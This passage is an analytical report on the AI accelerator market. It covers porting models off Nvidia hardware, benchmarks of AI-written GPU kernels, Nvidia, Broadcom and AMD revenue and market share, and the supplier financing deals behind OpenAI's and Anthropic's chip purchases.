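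Meta has adapted its training software to AMD's GPUs to cut costs and depend less on one supplier. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) describes the work, from the hardware to the training code. The paper has 58 authors, a rough indication of how much engineering was involved.

### What moving a model involves

Most researchers write models in PyTorch, a programming framework in which one line of code can specify a matrix multiplication. To run on a new chip, PyTorch needs code that sends each operation to that chip. Until recently, outside users of TPUs usually relied on a layer that translated PyTorch into JAX, Google's own framework, and this caused many problems. Google and Meta have released TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch code run on TPUs with few changes, according to InfoQ's *Google and Meta Open-Source TorchTPU to Bring Native PyTorch Support* (2026).

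Next, a compiler turns the model's operations into instructions for the chip. It orders the steps, merges some of them and assigns places in memory for the data. A program that compiles well for a GPU may compile badly for a TPU, which works best when the size of every block of numbers is fixed before compilation.

Compilers are rarely good enough for the operations that take the most time, so engineers write kernels for them. These are low-level routines that divide one operation among the parts of a chip and schedule its memory use. A team that leaves Nvidia needs equivalents for all the CUDA kernels its model uses, and has to write any that the new supplier's libraries lack. TorchTPU doesn't remove this work, because TPUs still need their own kernels.

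The chips also have to exchange results, and the best way to do that depends on how they are connected. For example, Google's engineers found that their TPU code made two exchanges in each layer of DeepSeek's V3 model, so they combined the two into one. Ibarra and colleagues put the saving at 80 microseconds per layer, or 4.6 milliseconds over 58 layers. A system that generates tokens one at a time, at 100 a second for a user, has only 10 milliseconds for each token.

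Finally, the team has to check that the model still gives equivalent answers. Different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the outputs don't match exactly. Engineers check that the results of individual layers match within a small tolerance, then rerun tests of the model's abilities. During training, they also have to watch for small errors that build up over weeks.

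*From CUDA and JAX to TorchTPU* (Lukyanenko, 2026) describes one small case, the move of a puzzle-solving model from an Nvidia A100 GPU to TPUs. Getting the model to run was easy, but training was 1.65 times slower than on the A100, and the search for solutions was 5.7 times slower than an earlier version written in JAX for TPUs. Lukyanenko then rewrote the attention code, gave all the data fixed sizes and corrected a subtle bug in the search. After these changes, training took about as long as on the A100, and the search ran 25% faster than the JAX version and found solutions of the same total length.

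Google spent hundreds of engineering hours tuning Qwen3.5 for the September benchmark, and that work gives good performance for only one model on one chip. The cost is small compared with contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, but a company with a few hundred GPUs would find it much harder to recoup.

### The three-day port

One account of Cembalest's note included the claim that Nvidia's CUDA advantage had "drained in 3 days". It almost certainly comes from a slide that Anthropic showed investors before its share offering. Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reported on 12 November, a few days before the note, that Claude Mythos Preview had adapted one of Anthropic's internal models to AMD's MI355X in about three days. The slide compared this with the 6 to 12 months that dozens of engineers usually need. Claude ported or wrote nearly all the kernels.

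In July, Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, had described what seems to be the same work. In Fierce Network's account, an engineer connected Claude to a rack of MI355X GPUs, told it to get the machine running and left for the weekend. Brown said the performance of Anthropic's leading model went "up and up and up" over those days.

A footnote on the slide limits the result to prompt processing for a single model, so it doesn't cover training or the full inference process. Prompt processing is probably one of the easier parts to move, because it handles many tokens at once and depends more on large multiplications than on memory speed. The move was also to an AMD GPU, and AMD designed its programming tools to resemble CUDA, so moving to a TPU would have required more rewriting.

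Anthropic described the result as usable performance, but didn't publish tokens per second or a comparison with Nvidia's GPUs. It also had an interest in impressing investors with what its own product could do. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) concludes more modestly that CUDA matters less if AI can write the code that ties models to Nvidia's chips. This seems right for a lab that has its own models and engineers who can check the results. AMD may benefit more than other suppliers because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, which SemiAnalysis thinks makes them easier for AI agents to work with.

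### Kernels written by AI

Research papers from 2026 report much weaker results than Anthropic's. In March, *CUDABench* (2026) tested how close AI-written kernels come to the highest speed a GPU allows. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash all scored about 40%, even on the easiest level. In May, *KernelBenchX* (2026) found that 46.6% of the AI-written kernels that gave correct answers were slower than ordinary PyTorch. The median speed-up was almost zero.

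*KernelBenchX* also found that speed carries over poorly between chips. For the median kernel, the speed-up on the best GPU was 2.15 times the speed-up on the worst, and in one case the ratio was 21.4. The GPUs in the paper's examples are all Nvidia's, so a kernel that is fast on one Nvidia GPU needs retuning for another. AI agents may reduce this work for every chipmaker, including Nvidia.

An AI model's success at writing kernels also depends on the programming language. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), the same AI model succeeded on its first attempt 10.7% of the time in Triton, a simpler language for GPU kernels, and never in CUDA. About 80% of the CUDA failures were compile errors in the code around the kernel. Triton also runs on AMD's GPUs, so AI models may be better at writing the kind of kernel that is easier to move. In a separate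 test, 22 kernels by GPT-5.6 passed every check, with a median speed-up of 1.235 times. Another three lost their claimed gains when the researchers timed them again.

These papers are compatible with Anthropic's result. First-attempt scores measure code written without any corrections, while Claude had a weekend with a real machine and could measure each change and try again. Mythos Preview is also more capable than the models in the March test. But the missing performance figures matter, because the papers show that a kernel can give correct answers and still waste more than half of a chip's capacity.

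A fast kernel may not speed up a whole model either, because production software merges operations and chooses the surrounding kernels. *KForge* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how the kernels it generates for four accelerators affect complete models.

### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia argues that customers buy full systems rather than chips, and that its networking, flexibility and resale value justify a higher price. Some evidence supports the systems argument. GB300 racks did better than separate TPUs for part of the range in September, and no chip has yet beaten Vera Rubin in the Trainium comparison. Most of the Nvidia capacity that OpenAI has announced will use Vera Rubin or its successors. But Vera Rubin is a generation newer than TPUv7, and Google's next inference chip, TPUv8i, adds the FP4 arithmetic that its predecessor lacks.

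Nvidia's published results mostly compare its new products with its old ones. Nvidia reports that Vera Rubin handles up to 30 times as much AgentX work per megawatt as GB300. It also reports that GB300 runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the Hopper generation on AgentPerf, a rival benchmark by the research firm Artificial Analysis. These results are good reasons to upgrade from an older Nvidia GPU, but they don't help a lab choose between Nvidia and Google.

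Networking is a weaker argument for Nvidia than it used to be. An Nvidia rack connects 72 GPUs at full speed, while a TPU pod can connect more than a thousand chips. AMD lists the same bandwidth inside its Helios rack as inside Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, and 50% more between racks. A larger system also doesn't always help. On the model MiniMax M3, Nvidia's ordinary eight-GPU servers delivered more performance per dollar than its racks, because the software that directs requests couldn't keep up.

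Nvidia's biggest advantage is flexibility. When a new model comes out, the developers of vLLM and SGLang concentrate on Nvidia's GPUs, so customers can usually run it on them immediately. Google's new software supported only one model at first. But CUDA doesn't guarantee good results. Kimi K3 was too large for one B200 server, and the B200 did worse on it than AMD's MI355X until vLLM's developers fixed a conflict between two techniques. Frontier labs also need less of this flexibility, because they know the design of their next model long before anyone else and can prepare kernels for it.

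The September figures allow a rough test of the resale argument. Suppose each chip runs continuously for four years and SemiAnalysis's costs include no resale value for either. A used B200 would then have to sell for about $11,000 more than a used TPU to match the TPU's cost per token at 100 tokens per second per user, or about $20,000 more at 20 tokens per second per user. Bernstein prices a GPU of that generation at nearly $30,000 without memory. An $11,000 premium is conceivable while GPUs are scarce, but a $20,000 premium is hard to imagine.

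Rapid progress in chips also tends to lower the resale value of older ones. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 in FP4 had 12 times the performance per dollar of the 2023-era H100 on Qwen3.5. If Vera Rubin comes close to 30 times GB300's output per megawatt, a company short of electricity will have little reason to keep a used GB300 running.

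## Sales and installed chips

Nvidia still gets most of the money spent on AI chips, and its data-centre sales more than doubled in the year to October 2026. Its share of spending has slipped by a few percentage points because Broadcom's sales grew even faster. That share is still about twice the 39% in Cembalest's count, but suppliers have not yet delivered most of the hardware in that count.

### Nvidia's latest quarter

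On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 110% from $51.2 billion a year earlier and 21% from the previous quarter. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. At Kress's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt, Vera Rubin sales came to half a gigawatt and total data-centre sales to about 2.7 gigawatts. At that rate, Nvidia would take about a year and a half to sell the 15.6 gigawatts that Cembalest's percentages seem to imply it will supply to the labs over several years.

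The growth came mainly from customers other than hyperscalers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, puts sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other companies at $47.5 billion, up 195%. That implies about $16.1 billion a year earlier, which leaves $35.1 billion for hyperscalers. Sales to hyperscalers have since risen 71% to $60.1 billion. The slower growth could mean that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are using more of their own chips. But hyperscalers, including Microsoft, also rent GPUs from the smaller clouds, and Nvidia records those GPUs as sales to the smaller clouds.

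Nvidia forecasts total revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to January 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). The forecast includes no sales of AI chips to Chinese data centres. It is 12% higher than the latest quarter's revenue, but the coming quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%.

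Nvidia now expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). In August it had expected about 70%.

Part of that growth will come from higher prices. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘The World on its Shoulders’ in AI. Nvidia’s Mega Week. ARD #147* that server makers have warned of price increases of roughly 17% on Blackwell and Rubin systems next year. If Nvidia received the full increase on everything it sold, a 75% rise in revenue would mean only about 50% more hardware. Nvidia's costs are also rising, and it forecasts a gross margin of 71–72% for the current quarter, down from about 75%.

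Nvidia's purchasing also suggests that it expects the growth to last. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to secwatch.observer. If revenue grows as Nvidia forecasts, fiscal 2028 sales will be about $740 billion, which would cost about $210 billion to supply at the new margin. The commitments would cover almost two years of those costs if they are all for parts and manufacturing.

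### Broadcom and AMD

Broadcom is growing faster from a much smaller base. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August, up 221% from a year earlier and 54% from the previous quarter, according to Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026). The company forecast $21.7 billion for the following quarter, up 236%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026). It will report that quarter's results on 9 December.

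These figures overstate Broadcom's sales of custom accelerators because they include networking chips, some of which could go into data centres that use Nvidia's GPUs. *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Hock Tan said on the September call that he hoped to speed up deliveries of Ironwood TPUs to Anthropic and Google. Tan also said that shipments of Jalapeno would "continue" and that Broadcom expected to ship Meta's custom accelerator in production quantities.

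AMD's data-centre revenue was $8.5 billion in the quarter to September, up 97% on the year and 27% on the quarter (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). AMD doesn't separate GPUs from server CPUs, but its chief executive, Lisa Su, said server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). If Su meant CPUs, as the context suggests, then the rest of the segment, mostly GPUs, grew by less than 97%. AMD's GPU sales would then have grown more slowly than Nvidia's data-centre business in the same season.

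That should change in 2027, because AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume only in the latest quarter. Su expects AMD's total revenue to grow by more than 80% next year, with about 80% of that revenue coming from data centres (박, 2026, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑*). If data centres account for about 62% of revenue in 2026, roughly the average of the last two quarters, AMD's data-centre sales would grow by about 130%, well above the 75% that Nvidia forecasts for itself.

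### TPUs and Trainium

Sales of Google's and Amazon's chips are harder to measure, because both companies use many of them for their own products and rent out others. Nvidia receives the full price of a GPU at once, while a rented TPU brings in cloud revenue over several years, and that revenue also covers the building, the electricity and the cloud company's profit.

The best substitute for TPU sales figures is what Google pays Broadcom. Based on Broadcom's disclosures, Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12–13 billion on the chips themselves in 2025, and says its total spending on TPU data centres was probably several times higher. Epoch AI also estimates that Google accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year, or roughly $18 billion. Google, which has the most established custom chip, therefore probably paid Nvidia more than it paid Broadcom for TPUs. The gap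 in computing power would be smaller, or might even favour TPUs, because Nvidia has higher margins and sells more of the surrounding equipment.

Google's purchases are growing quickly. Wheatley reports that Tan expects to ship Google "tens of billions of dollars worth of processors" in each of the next several years.

Trainium hardly appears in chip suppliers' results because Amazon develops it largely in-house, but the labs' contracts with AWS roughly indicate its scale. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $11 billion a year and the expansion of OpenAI's contract averages $12.5 billion, for a total of about $23.5 billion a year if both labs spread their payments evenly. Some of that may pay for other AWS services.

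### More revenue, smaller share

Nvidia can sell far more chips than it did a year ago and still lose market share if its competitors' sales grow faster. The table compares each supplier's latest reported quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

| Supplier | What the revenue covers | Year earlier | Latest quarter | Growth | Share of the three, year earlier | Share of the three, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
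| Nvidia | Data-centre products | $51.2 billion | $107.6 billion | 110% | 84% | 81% |
| Broadcom | AI chips, including networking | $5.2 billion | $16.7 billion | 221% | 9% | 13% |
| AMD | Data-centre GPUs and CPUs | $4.3 billion | $8.5 billion | 97% | 7% | 6% |
| All three | | $60.7 billion | $132.8 billion | 119% | 100% | 100% |

Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by $56.4 billion, almost five times Broadcom's increase. Its share of the three companies' combined revenue still fell by three percentage points, because its revenue grew 110% while the total grew 119%. AMD's share also fell, although its sales nearly doubled.

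Broadcom's quarter ended almost three months before Nvidia's, so comparing the two overstates Nvidia's share. Nvidia's share fell from 83% to 78% over the year if Broadcom's figures are instead its forecast of $21.7 billion for the quarter to about 1 November and its revenue for the same quarter a year earlier. The 78% is close to the 75% that Cembalest reported in June for 2026 as a whole, and it would be lower if it included Trainium and Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Nvidia still took about 74% of the three companies' added revenue on this basis, so it is losing share slowly.

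### What hyperscalers spend on Nvidia

Another way to look for a change is to compare Nvidia's sales with its biggest customers' capital spending. Chen (2026) did this for the Taiwanese publication DIGITIMES in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*. In the June 2026 quarter, the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment, 87% more than a year earlier. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue was $48.7 billion, or 26.8 cents for every dollar they spent, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier.

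If the ratio had stayed at its peak, Nvidia would have received about $60.3 billion from hyperscalers, or $11.6 billion more than it did. A switch to custom chips could explain some of the shortfall. Based on Nvidia's hyperscale sales of about $35.1 billion in the peak quarter, hyperscalers' capital spending was about $106 billion that quarter, and it rose by 72% over the three quarters. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $6.5 billion at the start of that period. It would have reached $11.1 billion if it had grown at the same rate as spending, but it reached $16.7 billion. The extra $5.6 billion is about half of Nvidia's shortfall.

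That estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Some of Broadcom's extra sales were of networking chips or to customers outside the five. But a custom chip usually costs less than the GPU it replaces, so each dollar spent on custom chips could reduce Nvidia's sales by more than a dollar.

The ratio can also fall when nobody switches chips. The cloud operators spent $2.01 on other things for every dollar they paid Nvidia at the peak, and $2.73 by June 2026. The ratio would have dropped by the same amount if they had bought the same mix of chips and buildings in both quarters, at the same prices from Nvidia, but everything else had become 36% more expensive.

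Some of those other costs, such as memory, have risen. Nvidia's GPU prices include the memory on the chips, but cloud companies also buy memory for ordinary servers and for TPU and Trainium systems. AMD told investors in November that higher memory and component costs were hurting PC sales, according to Kovar.

Buildings and power can lower the ratio because of when companies pay for them, as well as how much they cost. A company pays for land, construction and electrical equipment before it installs the chips, so when it starts many sites at once, its spending jumps before Nvidia's revenue does. Amazon's budget also includes warehouses, which have nothing to do with AI.

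Renting has a similar effect. If Microsoft rents Nvidia's GPUs from a smaller cloud instead of buying them, Nvidia's hyperscale revenue falls, even though Microsoft uses the same chips. Microsoft's capital spending may fall too, but Nvidia's share of spending is highest for new GPU data centres, so its average share of Microsoft's remaining spending goes down.

The two parts of the ratio may not cover the same companies either. Nvidia's recent figures imply that hyperscalers made up 69% of its data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2025. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's finance chief put the share of the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers at a little over 50% for the following quarter. Nvidia also said that hyperscaler revenue rose that quarter, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop, so its current hyperscaler category is probably broader than those five companies.

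Nvidia's hyperscale revenue then rose by 23% in one quarter, to $60.1 billion. The ratio of that revenue to the five companies' spending would have stayed at 26.8 cents on the dollar only if their spending had risen to about $224 billion. If their spending hadn't grown, the ratio would have returned to about 33 cents. A 17% price increase on the same chips would also have raised the June figure from 26.8 to 30 cents. A single quarter's ratio is therefore weak evidence that hyperscalers are leaving Nvidia, though a decline that continued for a couple of years would be stronger evidence.

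### Chips already running

A quarter's sales add to the installed base, which is all the chips customers have to compute with. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing power. It divides suppliers' reported revenue from each type of chip by the chip's average price to estimate the number sold, then checks the result against any volumes that companies or analysts have published. To compare different chips, it converts them into the equivalent number of H100s.

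Every step adds uncertainty. If the assumed average price is 10% too high, the estimated number of chips is about 9% too low. Suppliers rarely publish the prices that large customers pay, and hyperscalers pay less than the average. Epoch AI combines these uncertainties using Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each unknown from its plausible range and recalculates the result. The spread of results shows how far off the estimate could be, but its reliability depends on the ranges people choose.

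Working out who owns the chips is even harder. Epoch AI estimates the largest customers' shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue by combining Nvidia's remarks to investors with analysts' estimates, and checks Microsoft's and Meta's shares against their capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of that revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, and Amazon and Google for 9% each. The Amazon and Google figures are the least certain because both companies also spend heavily on their own chips.

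How Google is modeled affects any claim about a move away from Nvidia. Google might have cut its Nvidia purchases in 2025 as it made more TPUs. Epoch AI thinks a large cut is unlikely, partly because of reports of big Blackwell orders and partly because Nvidia's chips are still the most popular with cloud customers. One industry analyst has argued that Google had to buy many GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs.

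Epoch AI's ownership data also lag behind the newest deals. Its method, first written in April 2026, assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, so TPUs that Broadcom supplies directly to Anthropic would have to be counted differently. The data don't separately count chips smuggled into China.

The installed base is very young, so if customers switched away from Nvidia, its share of the base would fall soon after its share of sales did. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If total deliveries tripled every year, two-thirds of all the computing power ever delivered would be less than a year old. If Nvidia had 70% of the installed base at the start of such a year and supplied 60% of the year's deliveries, its share would fall to about 63% by the end of the year.

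### From a deal to a delivered chip

Suppliers book most chip revenue at delivery, so a deal can be public for years before it affects their sales. AMD and OpenAI, for example, announced their agreement in October 2025, but AMD did not begin volume shipments of the MI455X until the July–September quarter of 2026. By early November, OpenAI and Anthropic had only a small amount of this hardware running, in their first Helios racks.

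The rest will take much longer. According to Kovar, an analyst on AMD's November call referred to roughly 3 gigawatts of deployments planned for 2027 across all of AMD's customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered 8 gigawatts between them. Even if AMD gave them everything planned for 2027, almost 5 gigawatts would remain for 2028 or later.

The labs' other large deals are just as slow. Broadcom's last racks for OpenAI are due by the end of 2029, most of Anthropic's TPUs arrive from 2027 onward, and the Ohio campus opens in 2028 but won't be finished until 2032.

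The delay is partly because some products didn't exist when the companies signed, and partly because some sites still need buildings and power. Suppliers also have to reserve manufacturing capacity and memory ahead of time. Depending on the lease terms, Broadcom may record revenue from the TPU systems it leases to Anthropic either when it delivers them or over five years.

Chips also have to be installed after delivery. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Tan told analysts Broadcom could ship "significantly more" but wondered whether customers would install the chips on time. He said the company's forecast accounted for the availability of data-centre sites. A supplier's revenue can therefore rise some months before a lab can use the capacity.

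### When a real shift would reach sales

On these schedules, the labs' new mix of chips should have little effect on sales in 2026, begin to show in 2027 and have its largest effect in 2028 and 2029. Nvidia's share of deliveries to the labs could fall below 39% for a time, because much of the TPU, AMD and Broadcom capacity is due before the Ohio campus is finished.

Nvidia's share of the whole market would fall much less than its share at the labs. Suppose that in 2028 the labs install 10 gigawatts, a quarter of the roughly 40 in Cembalest's count, and everyone else installs 20. If Nvidia supplies 39% of the labs' chips, as J.P. Morgan's figure has it, and 75% of everyone else's, it would supply 18.9 of the 30 gigawatts, or 63%. Its share of revenue would probably be somewhat higher, because it earns more per gigawatt than most competitors.

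The companies' forecasts also rule out a sudden collapse in Nvidia's share. If Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue grew by 75%, to about $188 billion, Broadcom and AMD together would need about $295 billion a quarter for Nvidia's share of the three companies' total to fall to 39%. That is almost ten times their current revenue, using Broadcom's forecast for its latest quarter.

A smaller decline is plausible. On the same basis, Broadcom's and AMD's combined revenue has grown by about 180% in a year. If they repeated that and Nvidia grew by 75%, Nvidia's share of the three would drop from 78% to 69% by autumn 2027. Growth of 180% is hard to repeat from a larger base, so the decline might be smaller still. But if Nvidia's share is still close to 78% at the end of 2027, then either the labs' non-Nvidia chips have arrived late or Nvidia's other customers have bought enough GPUs to offset them.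 Data on Broadcom's and AMD's deliveries to the two labs could distinguish between these explanations, which sales figures alone couldn't do.

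## Whether the announced capacity will be built

Meeting the delivery dates for 2027 to 2029 depends on whether the labs can pay for the chips and factories can make them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can buy this much hardware out of its own earnings, so suppliers are investing in the labs, lending to them and guaranteeing their debts. TSMC makes all five groups of chips in Cembalest's count, so its manufacturing capacity limits all the suppliers.

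### AMD's warrant

In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at 1 cent each, RTÉ reported. AMD then had 1.62 billion shares and a market value of $267 billion, or about $165 a share. If OpenAI gets all the shares, it will pay $1.6 million for about 9% of the company.

The AMD shares become available to OpenAI in blocks. The first block depends on delivery of the first gigawatt of MI450 GPUs, and the last depends on purchases reaching 6 gigawatts, according to AMD's securities filing. AMD's share price also has to reach targets that rise to $600 for the last block, and each block has further technical and commercial conditions. Purchases by approved third parties count towards the 6 gigawatts, so a cloud company could buy the GPUs and rent them to OpenAI, and OpenAI could still receive the shares.

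A rough calculation shows how the warrant lowers OpenAI's effective price. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of AMD's systems costs $35.7 billion. If the site costs the same as for Vera Rubin, the racks account for about $23 billion of that. Suppose the warrant has six equal blocks, one for each gigawatt.

| Gigawatt | Assumed share price | Value of the block | Cost of racks after the shares | Discount |
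|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $165 | $4.4 billion | $18.6 billion | 19% |
| Sixth | $600 | $16 billion | $7 billion | 70% |

AMD pays for the discount with new shares instead of cash. Its other shareholders would own 91% of the company, but at a share price of $600 their shares would be worth 3.6 times as much as when the companies signed the deal. If the share price misses its targets, OpenAI gets a smaller discount and has less reason to buy the later gigawatts.

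### Stakes in Anthropic

After Anthropic's share offering, Amazon owns 14.7% of the company and Google owns 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values the two stakes at more than $300 billion. Amazon's early investments were loans it could convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, compared with $83 in the offering. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8% by converting the remaining loans.

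Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That would cover about 20 months of Anthropic's minimum payments to AWS, at $11 billion a year. Anthropic's customers or other investors have to provide the rest. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Google could therefore withhold money just when Anthropic was short of it.

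Alongside the offering, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Amazon already owns shares, so these purchases make every supplier in Cembalest's count a shareholder.

### Broadcom's guarantees

Broadcom has gone further than the others in helping a lab borrow. In June 2026 it set up a financing programme with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Broadcom (2026) said the programme was meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028. The first deal was $35 billion to finance a little over a gigawatt for Anthropic. On 26 October Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced another $63 billion for Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027.

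In the October deal, the lenders finance a new company that exists only to buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the loans. First-lien lenders have the first claim on the money. Blackstone is providing second-lien loans, which carry more risk because their claim comes after the first-lien lenders'.

Broadcom also promises the new company "residual value support" equal to the first-lien loans, in case the chips lose too much value. Those loans come to about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the $63 billion total, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. In the June deal, Broadcom guaranteed up to $29 billion of the $35 billion, or 83%. Across the two deals, it guarantees up to $72.5 billion of $98 billion.

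If Anthropic stopped paying before it had repaid anything, and the chips then sold for $20 billion, the first-lien lenders would take all of that and still be owed $23.5 billion. If the guarantee covers the whole shortfall, Broadcom would pay it, and the second-lien lenders would lose everything.

The guarantee also makes borrowing cheaper. An interest rate one percentage point lower on $43.5 billion would save the new company about $435 million a year, which it could pass on to Anthropic as lower rent.

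Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its rent. The 9% interest compounds, so every $1 billion left unpaid would grow to $1.54 billion after five years. The debt can convert into Anthropic shares, according to another Reuters story carried by KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Some defaults could make much of the lease due immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it.

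The loan and the guarantees add up to as much as $114.5 billion, nearly equal to the $115 billion of AI chip revenue that Broadcom forecasts for its 2027 fiscal year. Broadcom would lose the full $114.5 billion only if it lent the maximum amount and both the loan and the chips became worthless. The credit-rating agency Moody's warned in October that the risk would grow if Broadcom made several such deals in quick succession.

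At June's price of at most $35 billion per gigawatt, the programme's 20 gigawatts would cost up to $700 billion, and the two deals cover about a seventh of that. In August, *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (Deutscher, 2026) described plans for a single larger deal. If that became the October deal, it shrank by more than a third.

### Nvidia's $500 billion plan

According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia* (Pitcher, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026), Broadcom's June deal made Huang "irate", and he wanted a bigger one quickly. On 10 August Nvidia announced a plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for its customers. At Bernstein's cost estimate for Vera Rubin, $500 billion would pay for almost 13 gigawatts.

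Nvidia signed only memorandums of understanding, which resemble letters of intent. SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big* (2026) reported that the plan was not yet funded and had no specific customers or projects.

Under the plan, investors would lend against chips and the rent customers pay for them. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) predicts that lenders will bundle many of these loans and sell shares in the bundles to insurers, pension funds and others. A lender that sells its loans this way gets its money back sooner and can lend again. Nvidia would support the resale value of some hardware, but Roytburg (2026) reports that the structure is meant to limit Nvidia's own risk.

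As of 18 November, nobody had deployed any money under the plan, according to Pitcher and colleagues' sources. Investors had also become more sceptical after Huang's departure earlier that month. The comparison with Broadcom needs care, since much of the October money will pay for chips that don't arrive until 2027. But Broadcom's deals have named lenders, a named customer and fixed amounts, while Nvidia's plan has no published deal of that kind.

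Part of the reason may be that Broadcom took on most of the senior lenders' risk, while Nvidia wanted outside investors to carry more of it. Larger guarantees would have a cost for Nvidia too. Vested Finance's *Nvidia is quietly becoming the lender behind the entire AI boom* describes reports, from a few weeks before the plan, that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI and finance $350 billion of its chip purchases. On the day of those reports, the annual price of insurance against an Nvidia default rose by 0.14 percentage points to about 0.82% of the insured debt. That price is still cheap, but the rise was the largest in one day since the contracts began trading in November 2025.

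### Preference or finance

All five suppliers financially support at least one of the labs, so a supplier's share of announced capacity partly reflects how much support it was willing to offer.

| Supplier | Support for OpenAI | Support for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 billion of shares, guarantee of part of the Ohio lease | $10 billion of shares in the offering |
| Broadcom | Financing programme open to it | Up to $72.5 billion of guarantees, up to $42 billion of loans, shares in the offering |
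| Google | None known | 13.7% stake |
| AMD | Warrant for 160 million shares | Up to $5 billion of share purchases |
| Amazon | Investment announced with the Trainium deal | 14.7% stake |

Financing seems to explain AMD's share better than Google's. Public benchmarks gave OpenAI little reason to order 6 gigawatts from AMD, and the warrant could eventually pay for a large part of the order. Anthropic had used TPUs for years before Broadcom guaranteed any loans, and TPUs do well in independent tests. The guarantees probably affected how many TPUs Anthropic could commit to more than whether it wanted them.

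Nvidia's share also depends on financing. Nvidia's guarantee helped secure 4.25 of OpenAI's roughly 12 gigawatts for Nvidia systems. Without that capacity, Nvidia's share of the reconstructed count would fall from 39% to 32%, or 11.35 of 35.75 gigawatts. The 39% therefore can't be taken as the buyers' judgment of the chips' quality. Excluding every deal with supplier support would leave almost nothing to count.

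### Circular funding

Critics call these arrangements circular because a supplier's money can return to it as sales. Suppose a chipmaker with a 70% profit margin invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on that company's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. Because its $10 billion has come back, it has spent only the $3 billion needed to make the chips, and it owns shares in the lab. Those shares may prove a good investment if the lab finds enough paying users. Otherwise, the chipmaker has in effect given the chips away and reported $10 billion of revenue for them.

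Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies' revenue. SiliconANGLE's analysis makes the related objection to Nvidia's plan that "independent capital is not independent demand." Outside lenders can pay for chips for a few years, but the chips are worth having only if the labs' users create demand for them. In September Cembalest pointed out that an unusually high share of the profits of large US companies came from paper gains on Anthropic and OpenAI. A fall in the labs' value would therefore hurt some of the companies that fund them.

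Thompson (2026), in *Nvidia's Risky Business*, draws a parallel with Jay Cooke, the American banker who financed the Northern Pacific Railway from 1870. Other financiers turned his bonds down, so he sold them to the public, and his bank failed in 1873 when he ran out of buyers. Thompson thinks Nvidia's new ways of raising money for its customers greatly increase the risk of the AI build-out. But the railway eventually finished its line, after several bankruptcies. AI data centres could likewise open years late, under new owners, after the first investors have lost their money.

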